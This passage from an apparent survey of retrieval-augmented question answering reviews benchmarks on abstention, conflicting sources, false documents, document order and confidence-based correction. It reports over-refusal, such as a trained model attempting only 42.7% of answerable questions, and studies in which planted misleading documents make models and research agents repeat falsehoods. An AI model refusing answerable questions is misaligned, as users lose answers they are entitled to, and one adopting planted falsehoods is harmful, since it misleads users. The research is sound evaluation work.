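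Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moves models along the existing trade-off between correct abstention and attempt rate, not beyond it. This holds for the rates themselves, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Abstain-R1's correct abstention while attempting more questions. The accuracy figures suggest that Abstain-R1 still improved on its starting point, but it is unclear how much of this comes from training, because Abstain-R1 used a different prompt. With that prompt, the untrained model already reached 75.7% correct abstention at an attempt rate of 75.9%, which accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained.

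Trust-Align's training teaches the model to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. This difference can explain only a small part of the over-refusal. The retriever returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the documents-only rule perfectly would have attempted at least those. The larger Trust-Align model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, also refused too often. It attempted 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy over all of them fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

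### When the documents only look sufficient

A model that refuses perfectly when the answer is missing may still accept a document with a false answer. Such a document counts as sufficient context by definition. Setiawan tested this on three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question appeared with correct passages, with both correct passages and distractors, with distractors only, and with one misleading passage among four distractors. For the misleading passage, a program replaced the answer with a name, date or number of the same type. For example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in a text about the singer of a song.

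When told to abstain if the context lacked the information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answers were missing. This is far better than any result in RGB or DeclineCraft, in large part because the prompt restricted the models to the documents and made them fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". The instruction to abstain also made them refuse about a fifth of the questions when every passage was correct.

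With a misleading passage in the prompt, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Setiawan compared five policies. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over the three models and both question sets. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly when given only correct passages.

| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages | Over-refusal with mixed passages |
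|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2 | 91.7 | 2.2 |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6 | 79.3 | 8.7 |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 | 55.7 |
| Check passages against an answer from memory | 14.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |

Asking the model to reason first barely helped, because it reasoned about whether the passages contained an answer, and they did. Under the last two policies, the model is asked the same question without documents. If it answers with enough confidence, the system refuses under one policy when that answer conflicts with the one from the documents, and under the other when a separate model finds that a passage contradicts it. Both policies prevented most of the misled answers, but they also led the system to refuse more than half of the answerable questions when the passages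 were mixed, which makes it unusable for ordinary purposes.

The models' parametric knowledge was too poor for this task. Without documents, they answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading test correctly, so a confident answer from memory was often wrong and took precedence over a correct document. A larger model with better parametric knowledge would raise fewer false alarms, but Setiawan did not test one.

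## Combining documents, including ones that disagree (information integration)

One example question from Chen and colleagues is who won the men's and women's singles at the 2022 US Open. Carlos Alcaraz's name appears in one report and Iga Swiatek's in another. The reader has to identify the question's two parts, find a document for each, and match each name to the right event.

Most of ChatGLM2-6B's errors on RGB's two-part questions occurred at these steps. Chen and colleagues call it an ignoring error when the model answers only half of the question, a merging error when it gives one answer for both halves, and a misalignment error when it attaches a fact to the wrong half. One response can contain two of these errors, as when the model named *CODA* as the Best Picture winner of 2023 and left out the 2022 award.

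### Why the two halves interfere

When a question asks who was Super Bowl MVP in 2023, a report on the 2022 game is a distractor, but the model can use the year to rule it out. A question about both years requires both reports, so the model has to keep track of which name belongs to which year.

We can estimate how much this lowers accuracy from RGB's scores. We assume the documents with answers are split as evenly as possible between the two halves, and that ChatGPT answers each half as reliably as it answered single questions with the same number of helpful documents. With no distractors, one half has three documents and the other has two. ChatGPT's accuracy on single questions was 94% with three and 90% with two, so it should get both halves right about 0.94 × 0.90 = 85% of the time.

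| Distractors among the five documents | Expected accuracy on two-part questions | ChatGPT's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 55 |
| 1 | 81 | 51 |
| 2 | 68 | 34 |

Adding distractors lowers both columns by similar amounts, but ChatGPT scores at least 30 points below the estimate in every row. This gap suggests that either a document about the other half does more harm than an ordinary distractor, or ChatGPT handles two-part questions badly whatever the documents are. The merging and ignoring errors suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The estimate is rough because the even split is an assumption and each score comes from only 100 questions.

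Chen and colleagues suggest having the model break the question into parts and reason through them, although they note that this slows responses. Newer models do better on these questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 82% in the 2026 rerun, though it may have answered some questions from memory.

### Why documents contradict each other

Documents can also give different answers to the same question. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on why the documents disagree, and their examples show four causes.

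| Cause | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta handles the most passengers | Give both answers and explain how they differ |
| Outdated document | One page counts 258 visitors to the International Space Station as of May 2022, another 279 as of March 2024 | Give the newer figure, perhaps mentioning the older one |
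| False document | Season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on April 4, 2017, but one page gives May 30 | Give the correct date and ignore the other |
| Real disagreement | Sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report both sides neutrally |

No single rule works for all four cases. A model that always listed every answer would do well on the airport question but would repeat the false *Prison Break* date. A model that always chose the newest document would leave out one side of the fasting debate.

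Some contradictions disappear when the model is given more text. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets give 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. Cattan and colleagues found that the full articles described different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. A RAG system that cuts documents into very short passages can create false contradictions in the same way.

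### Conflicts in search results

Cattan and colleagues built the CONFLICTS benchmark from 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Two trained annotators labelled each set of results independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the label. They found no conflict in 161 sets, several compatible answers in 115, disputed opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and false information in only 5.

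The queries came from datasets known to produce conflicts, so these shares don't describe ordinary searches. Still, outdated information caused about twelve times as many conflicts as false information. Cattan and colleagues think false information was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Most research on false documents, by contrast, uses falsehoods planted by the researchers.

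They then had models answer the queries and used a model to judge whether each response suited the type of conflict. The table shows the share of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, with thinking mode on.

| Type | Queries | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Several compatible answers | 115 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
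| Outdated or false information | 67 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Disputed opinions or research | 115 | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model usually presented only one side of a dispute or clearly favoured one. Having it predict the type first raised its overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%. All of that gain came from disputes, where it gave about 43 more suitable responses. On the other types it gave about five fewer, mostly because it found conflicts where there were none.

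Supplying the correct type helped least with outdated and false information. This makes sense, because a model told that one of nine pages is false still doesn't know which one. On questions with a single answer, 90.8% of the model's responses included the right answer, but a response can do so and still mislead the user, for example by giving both April 4 and May 30 for *Prison Break*.

#### The 2026 rerun

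Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the type of conflict for 61.3% of them, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 70.0%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash think for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

Removing publication dates from the search results made no significant difference to how well Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the conflict. Khatri and colleagues suggest that models recognise outdated pages by their content, including phrases like "as of". They tested only labelling, so dates may still help a model choose the newer answer.

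The rerun also casts doubt on the 2025 scores. With the same answer prompt and no information about the type, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking gave suitable responses 87.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% in 2025. On disputes, it reached 82.4%. Khatri and colleagues say that their judge gave higher ratings, so the 36.2% in the table above may partly reflect a strict judge. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 responses, but about 90% of those responses were suitable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed almost as often.

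Having a model first predict the type of conflict raised the score by 3.7 points according to this judge, but another judge showed a drop of 1.5 points, which could be chance. Supplying the correct type helped under both judges, so knowing the cause of a conflict is useful, but it is unclear whether a model can guess it accurately enough to improve its answers.

*ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on why the documents disagree. It flags a claim in a response as overconfident if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. By that test, stating plainly that *Prison Break* returned on April 4 would be overconfident, although Cattan and colleagues consider it the ideal response.

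### Several kinds of conflict in one prompt

A prompt may contain more than one kind of conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses Michael Jordan's year of birth as an example. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player. The model should answer with 1963 and 1956 but not 1998. Counting documents can't separate the correct 1956 from the false 1998, because each appears in one document. The model has to distinguish the professor from the basketball player and recognize that the false document contradicts another document about the same person.

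Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions of this kind. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. Wang and colleagues added up to two documents in which they had replaced the answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A prompt contains 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

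They also propose a method called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate the documents. Each copy, or agent, reads only one document and answers from it. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents then read this summary and can revise their answers:

rᵢ(t) = L(q, dᵢ, y(t−1), e(t−1))

(y(t), e(t)) = A(r₁(t), …, rₙ(t))

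Here rᵢ(t) is the answer of agent i in round t, L is the language model, q is the question and dᵢ is the agent's document. A is the aggregator, y is its joint answer and e is its explanation. There is no summary in the first round. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer or after three rounds.

The next table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents in one prompt. AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions without false documents, and the FaithEval questions have one right answer and some false documents.

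| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG helped most on FaithEval and least on RAMDocs, the dataset it was meant for. Llama's gain on RAMDocs was nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a prompt with five or six documents can require about 20 model calls.

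Much of the benefit comes from reading the documents separately, before any debate. On FaithEval, Llama scored 37.8% after one round with the aggregator, 10.5 points above the single prompt. Further rounds added 5.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested Astute RAG, which groups the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent clusters and answers from the most reliable one. Looking for one reliable answer can work badly when several answers are right. With GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG raised the FaithEval score from 21% to 34% but cut the AmbigDocs score from 51.5% to 15%.

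### How many documents support the false answer

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of false documents, using 200 questions with two valid answers and one document for each. As the number of documents supporting the same false answer rose to three, Llama 3.3's score with a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed higher. With three false documents, a model that follows the majority will be wrong, and it could detect the error only from its parametric knowledge or oddities in the text. Strict scoring also lowers the scores, because a response that lists all three answers counts as a failure.

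Even when every document was true, the single-prompt score was up to 8% lower if one valid answer had three documents and the other had one, compared with one document each. The model tended to leave out the answer with fewer documents.

In an earlier study, *Why So Gullible?* (2023), Hong, Kim and colleagues varied the share of false documents among the top five retrieved for questions from Natural Questions. To make a document false, they replaced the correct answer with a random name or other entity of the same type. They tested GPT-3.5 and FiD, a smaller model that encodes each document separately and then answers from all of them. They also trained a detector to spot the altered documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

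| Documents altered | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with detector | FiD | FiD with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.2 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| 15% | 45.0 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| 25% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 35% | 24.2 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 36.4 |

GPT-3.5 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly with no documents, so it would have done better without retrieval when 35% of the documents were altered. Many retrieved documents don't mention the answer at all. In a sample of 320, Hong and colleagues found only 146 that they could alter. If that is typical, then with 35% of all documents altered, about three quarters of those that gave an answer gave the false one.

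Models can adopt a false answer even when most documents don't support it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, models that search repeatedly before answering, by adding a single misleading document to what they can find. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points among four models that did well without the document, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 81.7% to 15.7%. These models switched to the false answer on 73–98% of the tasks they had solved without it.

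In all 100 runs with the false document available, GPT-5.4 retrieved both the truth and the falsehood, so its errors were not simply a failure to find the truth. It also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, perhaps because the misleading document contained a ready answer. Accuracy fell less with a different agent program, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22%.

### Training a model to spot false documents

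The detector built by Hong and colleagues is a single extra layer in FiD that estimates whether each document has been altered. They trained it together with the rest of the model by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa penalises wrong answers, and L_bce penalises wrong labels for the documents. L_contra compares altered documents with original ones, so that the more numerous originals don't dominate training. GPT-3.5 could not be modified in this way, so the detector's labels were put in the prompt instead.

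When a quarter of the documents were false, the detector found 65% of the false ones, and 96% of the documents it flagged were false. When GPT-3.5 was asked to find the false documents itself, only 32% of those it flagged were false, not far above the 25% expected from flagging at random.

The detector judges each document without comparing it with the others, and FiD could answer only 14.7% of the questions from memory, so the detector probably lacked the correct answer to most questions. It may have learned to recognise traces of the editing. In one altered document, Patrick Denham replaces Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret, but his wife is still called Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of the documents they examined.

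They therefore built a second dataset, MacNoise, by having GPT-4 rewrite the documents more smoothly. On the same development questions, the detector's average benefit to FiD shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3, even after retraining it on documents written by GPT-3.5. The detector had to be trained on both kinds of false document to handle both. False documents from real sources might lack the signs it learned from either kind.

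A current model can find some false documents without special training. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose search results agreed and altered one result for each query. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals. It reported no conflict in 28.1% of the altered sets.

### The influence of document order

The order of the documents can also affect a model's answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of six kinds of conflict. When the conflict involved false information, GPT-5 chose the correct answer in 61.5% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. GPT-5 had written some of the false evidence in the style of a research abstract with citations. Such texts may contain nothing to show which one is false, so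 a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning.

To find out how much each document contributed to a response, Yang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. With two documents, the credit for document 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v measures how probable the response is, according to a separate small model, when the prompt contains only the listed documents. The formula averages how much document 1 adds on its own and how much it adds to document 2.

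In questions about different people or things with the same name, the first document received 69% of the credit for Llama-3.1-8B's responses. The prompts averaged about three documents, so an even share would have been around a third. Yang and colleagues found that the first document had the most influence in all seven models, and that shuffling the documents did not remove the effect. In the 2024 experiments with Llama 2, however, the answer helped most when it was at the end of the prompt, so the favoured position may depend on the model and the task.

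They reduced the bias by changing the model's internal activations. They measured the activations when the model read each document alone, then pushed the activations from reading all the documents together towards the average of those measurements. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on false information from 27.5% to 35.4% and on conflicts over time from 19.5% to 38.7%. The larger gpt-oss-20b gained only 4.2 points on false information and 0.9 points on conflicts over time. The method needs access to the model's activations, so users of closed models can't apply it. Those users can still ask the same question with the documents in a different order and see whether the answer changes.

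## Resisting false documents (counterfactual robustness)

A false document can override a model's knowledge only if the model had that knowledge. If a document falsely reports that Haruki Murakami won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model trained before the October 2022 announcement may repeat the error, and so may a model that had learned that Annie Ernaux won. The document has overridden knowledge only in the second model. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to find out whether each model had the correct answer before it was given the document.

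### Checking what the model knew

The standard method is a no-document probe. The experimenter asks a model questions without documents, keeps the ones it answers correctly, and asks those again, each with a document that states a false answer. The model may repeat its original answer, adopt the document's answer, or give a third one. The false-answer adoption rate is the share of the kept questions on which the model adopts the document's answer.

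Skipping the probe inflates this rate. In ClashEval, a benchmark described below, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without documents. On those questions, it adopted a false document's answer 60.8% of the time. On questions it had got wrong, it adopted a true document's answer 90.3% of the time. If it also adopted false documents' answers 90.3% of the time on the questions it had got wrong, the adoption rate over all questions would be about 77%, 16 points higher than on the questions it had answered correctly.

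RGB used its probe to screen whole models rather than individual questions, so ChatGPT's 9% accuracy with false documents is calculated over all 100 questions, including the 11 it got wrong in the probe.

A correct answer in the probe can also be a lucky guess, especially on a multiple-choice test, so some experimenters add further checks.

### Replacing a name

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created false documents by entity substitution. If the answer to a question was a person, date, number, organisation or place, a program replaced every mention of it in the passage with another entity. For example, the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

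They summarised the responses with the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out responses that match neither answer. In one experiment p_o was 17% and p_s was 47%, which gives a ratio of 27% but leaves out the other 36% of responses. For example, when an altered passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird".

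Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model they trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. It still gave the original answer for up to 20% of the altered passages after training on Natural Questions, and for up to 75% after training on news questions. Larger versions gave the original answer more often. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

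Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because a reader that answers from memory can't keep up with changing facts. They added altered passages to the training data, which cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. RGB's counterfactual test, introduced two years later, instead rewards models for answering from memory when a passage is false.

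Their experiments did not test the model without a document. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, which it could do just by reading. On questions whose answers had never appeared in training, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the extra training. Either the model trusted those passages more, or it had no memory of the answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out that the ratio can't distinguish between different kinds of behaviour when the model may never have known the original answer.

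A reader's tendency to repeat memorised answers also depended on how it was trained. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with FiD, giving it 100 passages per question and replacing the answer in all of them. The memorisation ratio was 3.6%, compared with 27% in the 2021 study. Part of that drop comes from other differences between the studies, since FiD's ratio was only 14.1% when they trained and tested it on one passage. But a version trained on 20 passages and then given only one had a ratio of 1.6%, so the number of passages at test time doesn't explain the drop. The top 20 passages contained the answer for 83% of the questions, and the top passage alone for 48.5%. It seems that a reader learns to rely on its passages if they usually contain the answer during training.

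### Evidence written from scratch

Entity substitution can make a text contradict itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital, despite instructions to answer from the text. To test whether models resist false claims or only badly edited text, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write new passages that argue coherently for a different answer.

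Xie and colleagues also checked each model's own answers more carefully. The model answered a question without documents and explained its answer. A second model confirmed that the explanation supported the answer and that the new passage supported the opposing one. They then showed the first model its own explanation, asked the question again, and dropped the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, this last check removed 4.7% of ChatGPT's remaining answers and 16.6% of those from Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model.

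In the main test, the models chose between their own answer, the opposing answer and "Uncertain". The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, in percent, as the number of passages on each side changes.

| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
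| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

All three models gave up their own answers almost every time when they were given only opposing passages. When supporting passages were included too, GPT-4 kept its answer half the time, even when outnumbered two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which chose the opposing answer slightly more often when each side had one passage.

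The 3.7% isn't quite a measure of resistance to falsehoods, because Xie and colleagues also included questions that the models had answered wrongly. One model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so giving in was the right response. Without documents, ChatGPT got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right, so perhaps half of the opposing passages were correct. Even if every answer it kept was correct, it would still have adopted around 93% of the false answers.

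A passage needs some supporting detail to have this effect. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage that agreed with its answer and one that contradicted it, then cut one of them down to the bare answer. ChatGPT accepted the opposing passage on 56.7% of questions when it was full length and 18.8% when it was shortened. Shortening the passage that agreed with ChatGPT made almost no difference, presumably because the model had already learned the supporting facts.

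Models may not detect every swapped name. RGB's developers also changed only the answers in existing documents, though by hand, and ChatGPT rarely resisted the false versions. Careful editing may mislead models as effectively as a newly written passage.

### ClashEval: how false is the document?

The studies above treat a document as either true or false. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the stated answer was from the truth. GPT-4o wrote questions from web pages in six domains and checked many of them for quality. The paper reports 1,294 questions in total, but its domain counts add up to 1,278.

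| Domain | Questions | Changes to the answer | GPT-4o's accuracy without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 | 57.8 |
| News | 238 | Multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 | 8.8 |
| Olympic records | 191 | Multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 | 62.8 |
| Years | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years in either direction, ten versions | 54.0 |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 44.5 |
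| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 57.5 |

A slight change turns the name Bob Green into Rob Greene, a significant one turns it into the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, and a comical one turns it into Blob Lawnface. The same three changes turn Miami into Fort Lauderdale, Marisole and Miameme. The domain sizes imply almost 10,000 altered question-document pairs. Because the news stories date from March 2024, the models knew few of the answers, so the news questions mostly test whether a model accepts a true document.

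One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg. The model answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the original document. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

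The model's first answer for the dose was wrong, so this question can't test whether it would give up a correct one. The benchmark scores only its response to the original document, which counts as a successful correction. It doesn't score the responses to the altered documents because both the documents and the model's first answer were wrong. If the model had correctly answered 30 mg at first, switching to 45 mg would have counted as an error.

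The checks did not catch every bad question. One printed example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. The "false" value of 8 minutes and 10 seconds, made by multiplying the time by ten, is closer to a realistic time than the reference answer.

#### Measuring both kinds of error

Wu and colleagues define three measures. Let K mean that the model's answer without documents is right, D that the document is right, and R that the model's answer with the document in the prompt is right. The measures are then

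accuracy = P(R | D or K)

context bias = P(not R | K and not D)

prior bias = P(not R | D and not K)

Context bias means replacing a right answer with a false one from a document, and prior bias means keeping a wrong answer when the document is right. A model that always ignored its documents would have a context bias of 0% and a prior bias of 100%, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only false documents. A model that always copied the document would have the opposite biases. If both kinds of conflict were equally common, each model would be right half the time.

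The results for the six models follow, in percent. The left three columns cover cases where only the model's own answer was correct, and the right three cover cases where only the document was correct.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the false answer | Gave another answer | Took the right answer | Kept its wrong answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
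| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 |

The abstract reports that models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", and later summaries often repeat this as a finding about language models in general. Only two of the six models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, did so more than 60% of the time. The average was 49%, and Claude Opus accepted the false answer about half as often as GPT-4o.

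Opus and GPT-4o accepted true documents equally often, at about 90%, and knew almost the same share of answers beforehand. Opus therefore resisted false documents by better recognizing which ones to reject, rather than by distrusting documents in general. Llama 3 also adopted false answers less often than GPT-4o, but only because it gave a third answer, neither its own nor the document's, in about a quarter of the cases. It kept its correct answer less often than any other model.

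The paper also gives Opus a context bias of 15.7%, half of its false-answer adoption rate of 31.3%. The context and prior biases of all six models are half of the matching figures in the table above, apart from rounding. Accuracy is the average of the two success rates, so for Opus it is (58.5 + 90.1) / 2 = 74.3%. Wu and colleagues don't explain these figures, but pooling the two kinds of conflict in equal numbers and counting each error as a share of the whole pool would give the same figures. The document is right in half of the pool, so taking its answer can't be an error there. The 15.7% is the share of all conflicts in which Opus wrongly took the document's answer.

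Neither figure quite follows the written definition of context bias, which counts every wrong response. Opus would score 41.5% by that definition, because it also gave some other answer in 10.2% of cases.

#### Plausible values and uncertain models

Models accepted a false answer less often the further it was from the truth. This makes sense for absurd answers, such as a dose of 300 mg or a politician called Blob Lawnface, which a model can reject without being sure of the right one. Models were therefore most likely to accept errors that a human reader would also be least likely to notice, such as a dose of 45 mg instead of 30 mg. This pattern holds only on average. In the speed skating example, the model rejected the correct time divided by ten but accepted it multiplied by ten.

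Wu and colleagues also found that the more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it took the document's answer. They estimated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer without documents. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the domain, so a fully confident model would follow the document only 10 to 45 percentage points less often than a completely unsure one.

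These probabilities are also a poor guide to some models' accuracy. Llama 3 assigned its answers an average probability of 73% but answered only 22.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o assigned a lower average, 67.5%, and was right twice as often.

GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt told it to use its "reasonable judgment" than when the prompt told it to keep strictly to them, especially if it was confident.

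#### From one document to five

Most of ClashEval puts a single document in the prompt, but Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus with five.

| Response | GPT-4o, one document | GPT-4o, five | Claude Opus, one document | Claude Opus, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its right answer | 35.5 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| Took the false answer | 58.2 | 38.3 | 28.7 | 23.7 |
| Took the right answer from a document | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.1 | 77.8 |

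The figures for one document differ slightly from the main results, and here even GPT-4o's adoption rate is below 60%. With five documents, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 20 points less often, and its success rate with true documents fell by only 3.5 points. Opus kept just one more right answer per hundred when the document was false and missed 12 more corrections per hundred when it was true. The two success rates average about 70% for both models, which is higher than with one document for GPT-4o and lower for Opus. The extra documents probably draw attention away from the one that answers the question, whether it is true or false.

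### Using the model's confidence to choose an answer

The link between confidence and adoption suggests a simple correction. The system answers the question once with the document and once without, then compares the average token probabilities of the two answers. It returns the answer from memory if that has the higher probability, and otherwise returns the answer based on the document.

The probabilities for answers from memory are spread almost evenly, while those for answers from a document are heavily skewed, so Wu and colleagues also tried a calibrated version that compares percentiles. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80, which is higher than for 80% of its answers from memory. It gives the document's answer 0.95, which is higher than for only 40% of its answers from documents. The raw comparison selects the document's answer, but the calibrated version selects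 the model's own.

The next table doubles the paper's pooled error rates so that they match the percentages in the main results, apart from rounding.

| Model and method | Took the false answer | Kept its wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no correction | 60.8 | 4.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o, raw probabilities | 38.8 | 8.6 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o, calibrated | 21.4 | 17.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5, no correction | 62.6 | 5.6 | 53.9 |
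| GPT-3.5, raw probabilities | 50.6 | 11.2 | 59.6 |
| GPT-3.5, calibrated | 22.0 | 29.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, no correction | 52.8 | 4.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw probabilities | 47.0 | 9.2 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, calibrated | 22.2 | 37.6 | 64.9 |

The calibrated version cut GPT-4o's adoption rate by almost two thirds, but GPT-4o then kept its own wrong answer four times as often. For Llama 3, that error rose from 4% to 38%, which is unsurprising because the model's confidence is a poor predictor of its accuracy.

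The accuracy gains also depend on the assumption that the document is wrong in half of all conflicts. Judging by the figures for GPT-4o, the calibrated correction helps only if the document is wrong in at least about 23% of conflicts. Below that, the model loses more correct answers by rejecting accurate documents than it gains by rejecting false ones. A system that searches a carefully maintained collection could easily fall below that threshold.

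Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the correction independently in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, using ClashEval and five other question sets. The model couldn't answer some of the questions from memory, so its accuracy without documents is roughly the most it could achieve with false ones. GPT-4o's results were as follows, in percent.

| Question set | No document | False document | False document, corrected | True document | True document, corrected |
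|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClashEval | 39.0 | 24.7 | 39.0 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| FreshQA | 63.3 | 5.7 | 39.7 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Natural Questions | 66.7 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| PopQA | 81.0 | 12.3 | 66.7 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| RedditQA | 84.1 | 12.5 | 71.6 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| TriviaQA | 90.7 | 23.3 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 94.3 |

On ClashEval, the correction added 14.3 points with false documents and lost 7.7 with true ones, so it would give a net gain only if more than about 35% of the documents were false. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o answered nine in ten questions correctly without retrieval, the correction added 52 points and lost 1.7, which lowers that threshold to about 3%. The method works well where the model can already answer most questions unaided, but retrieval is least needed there.

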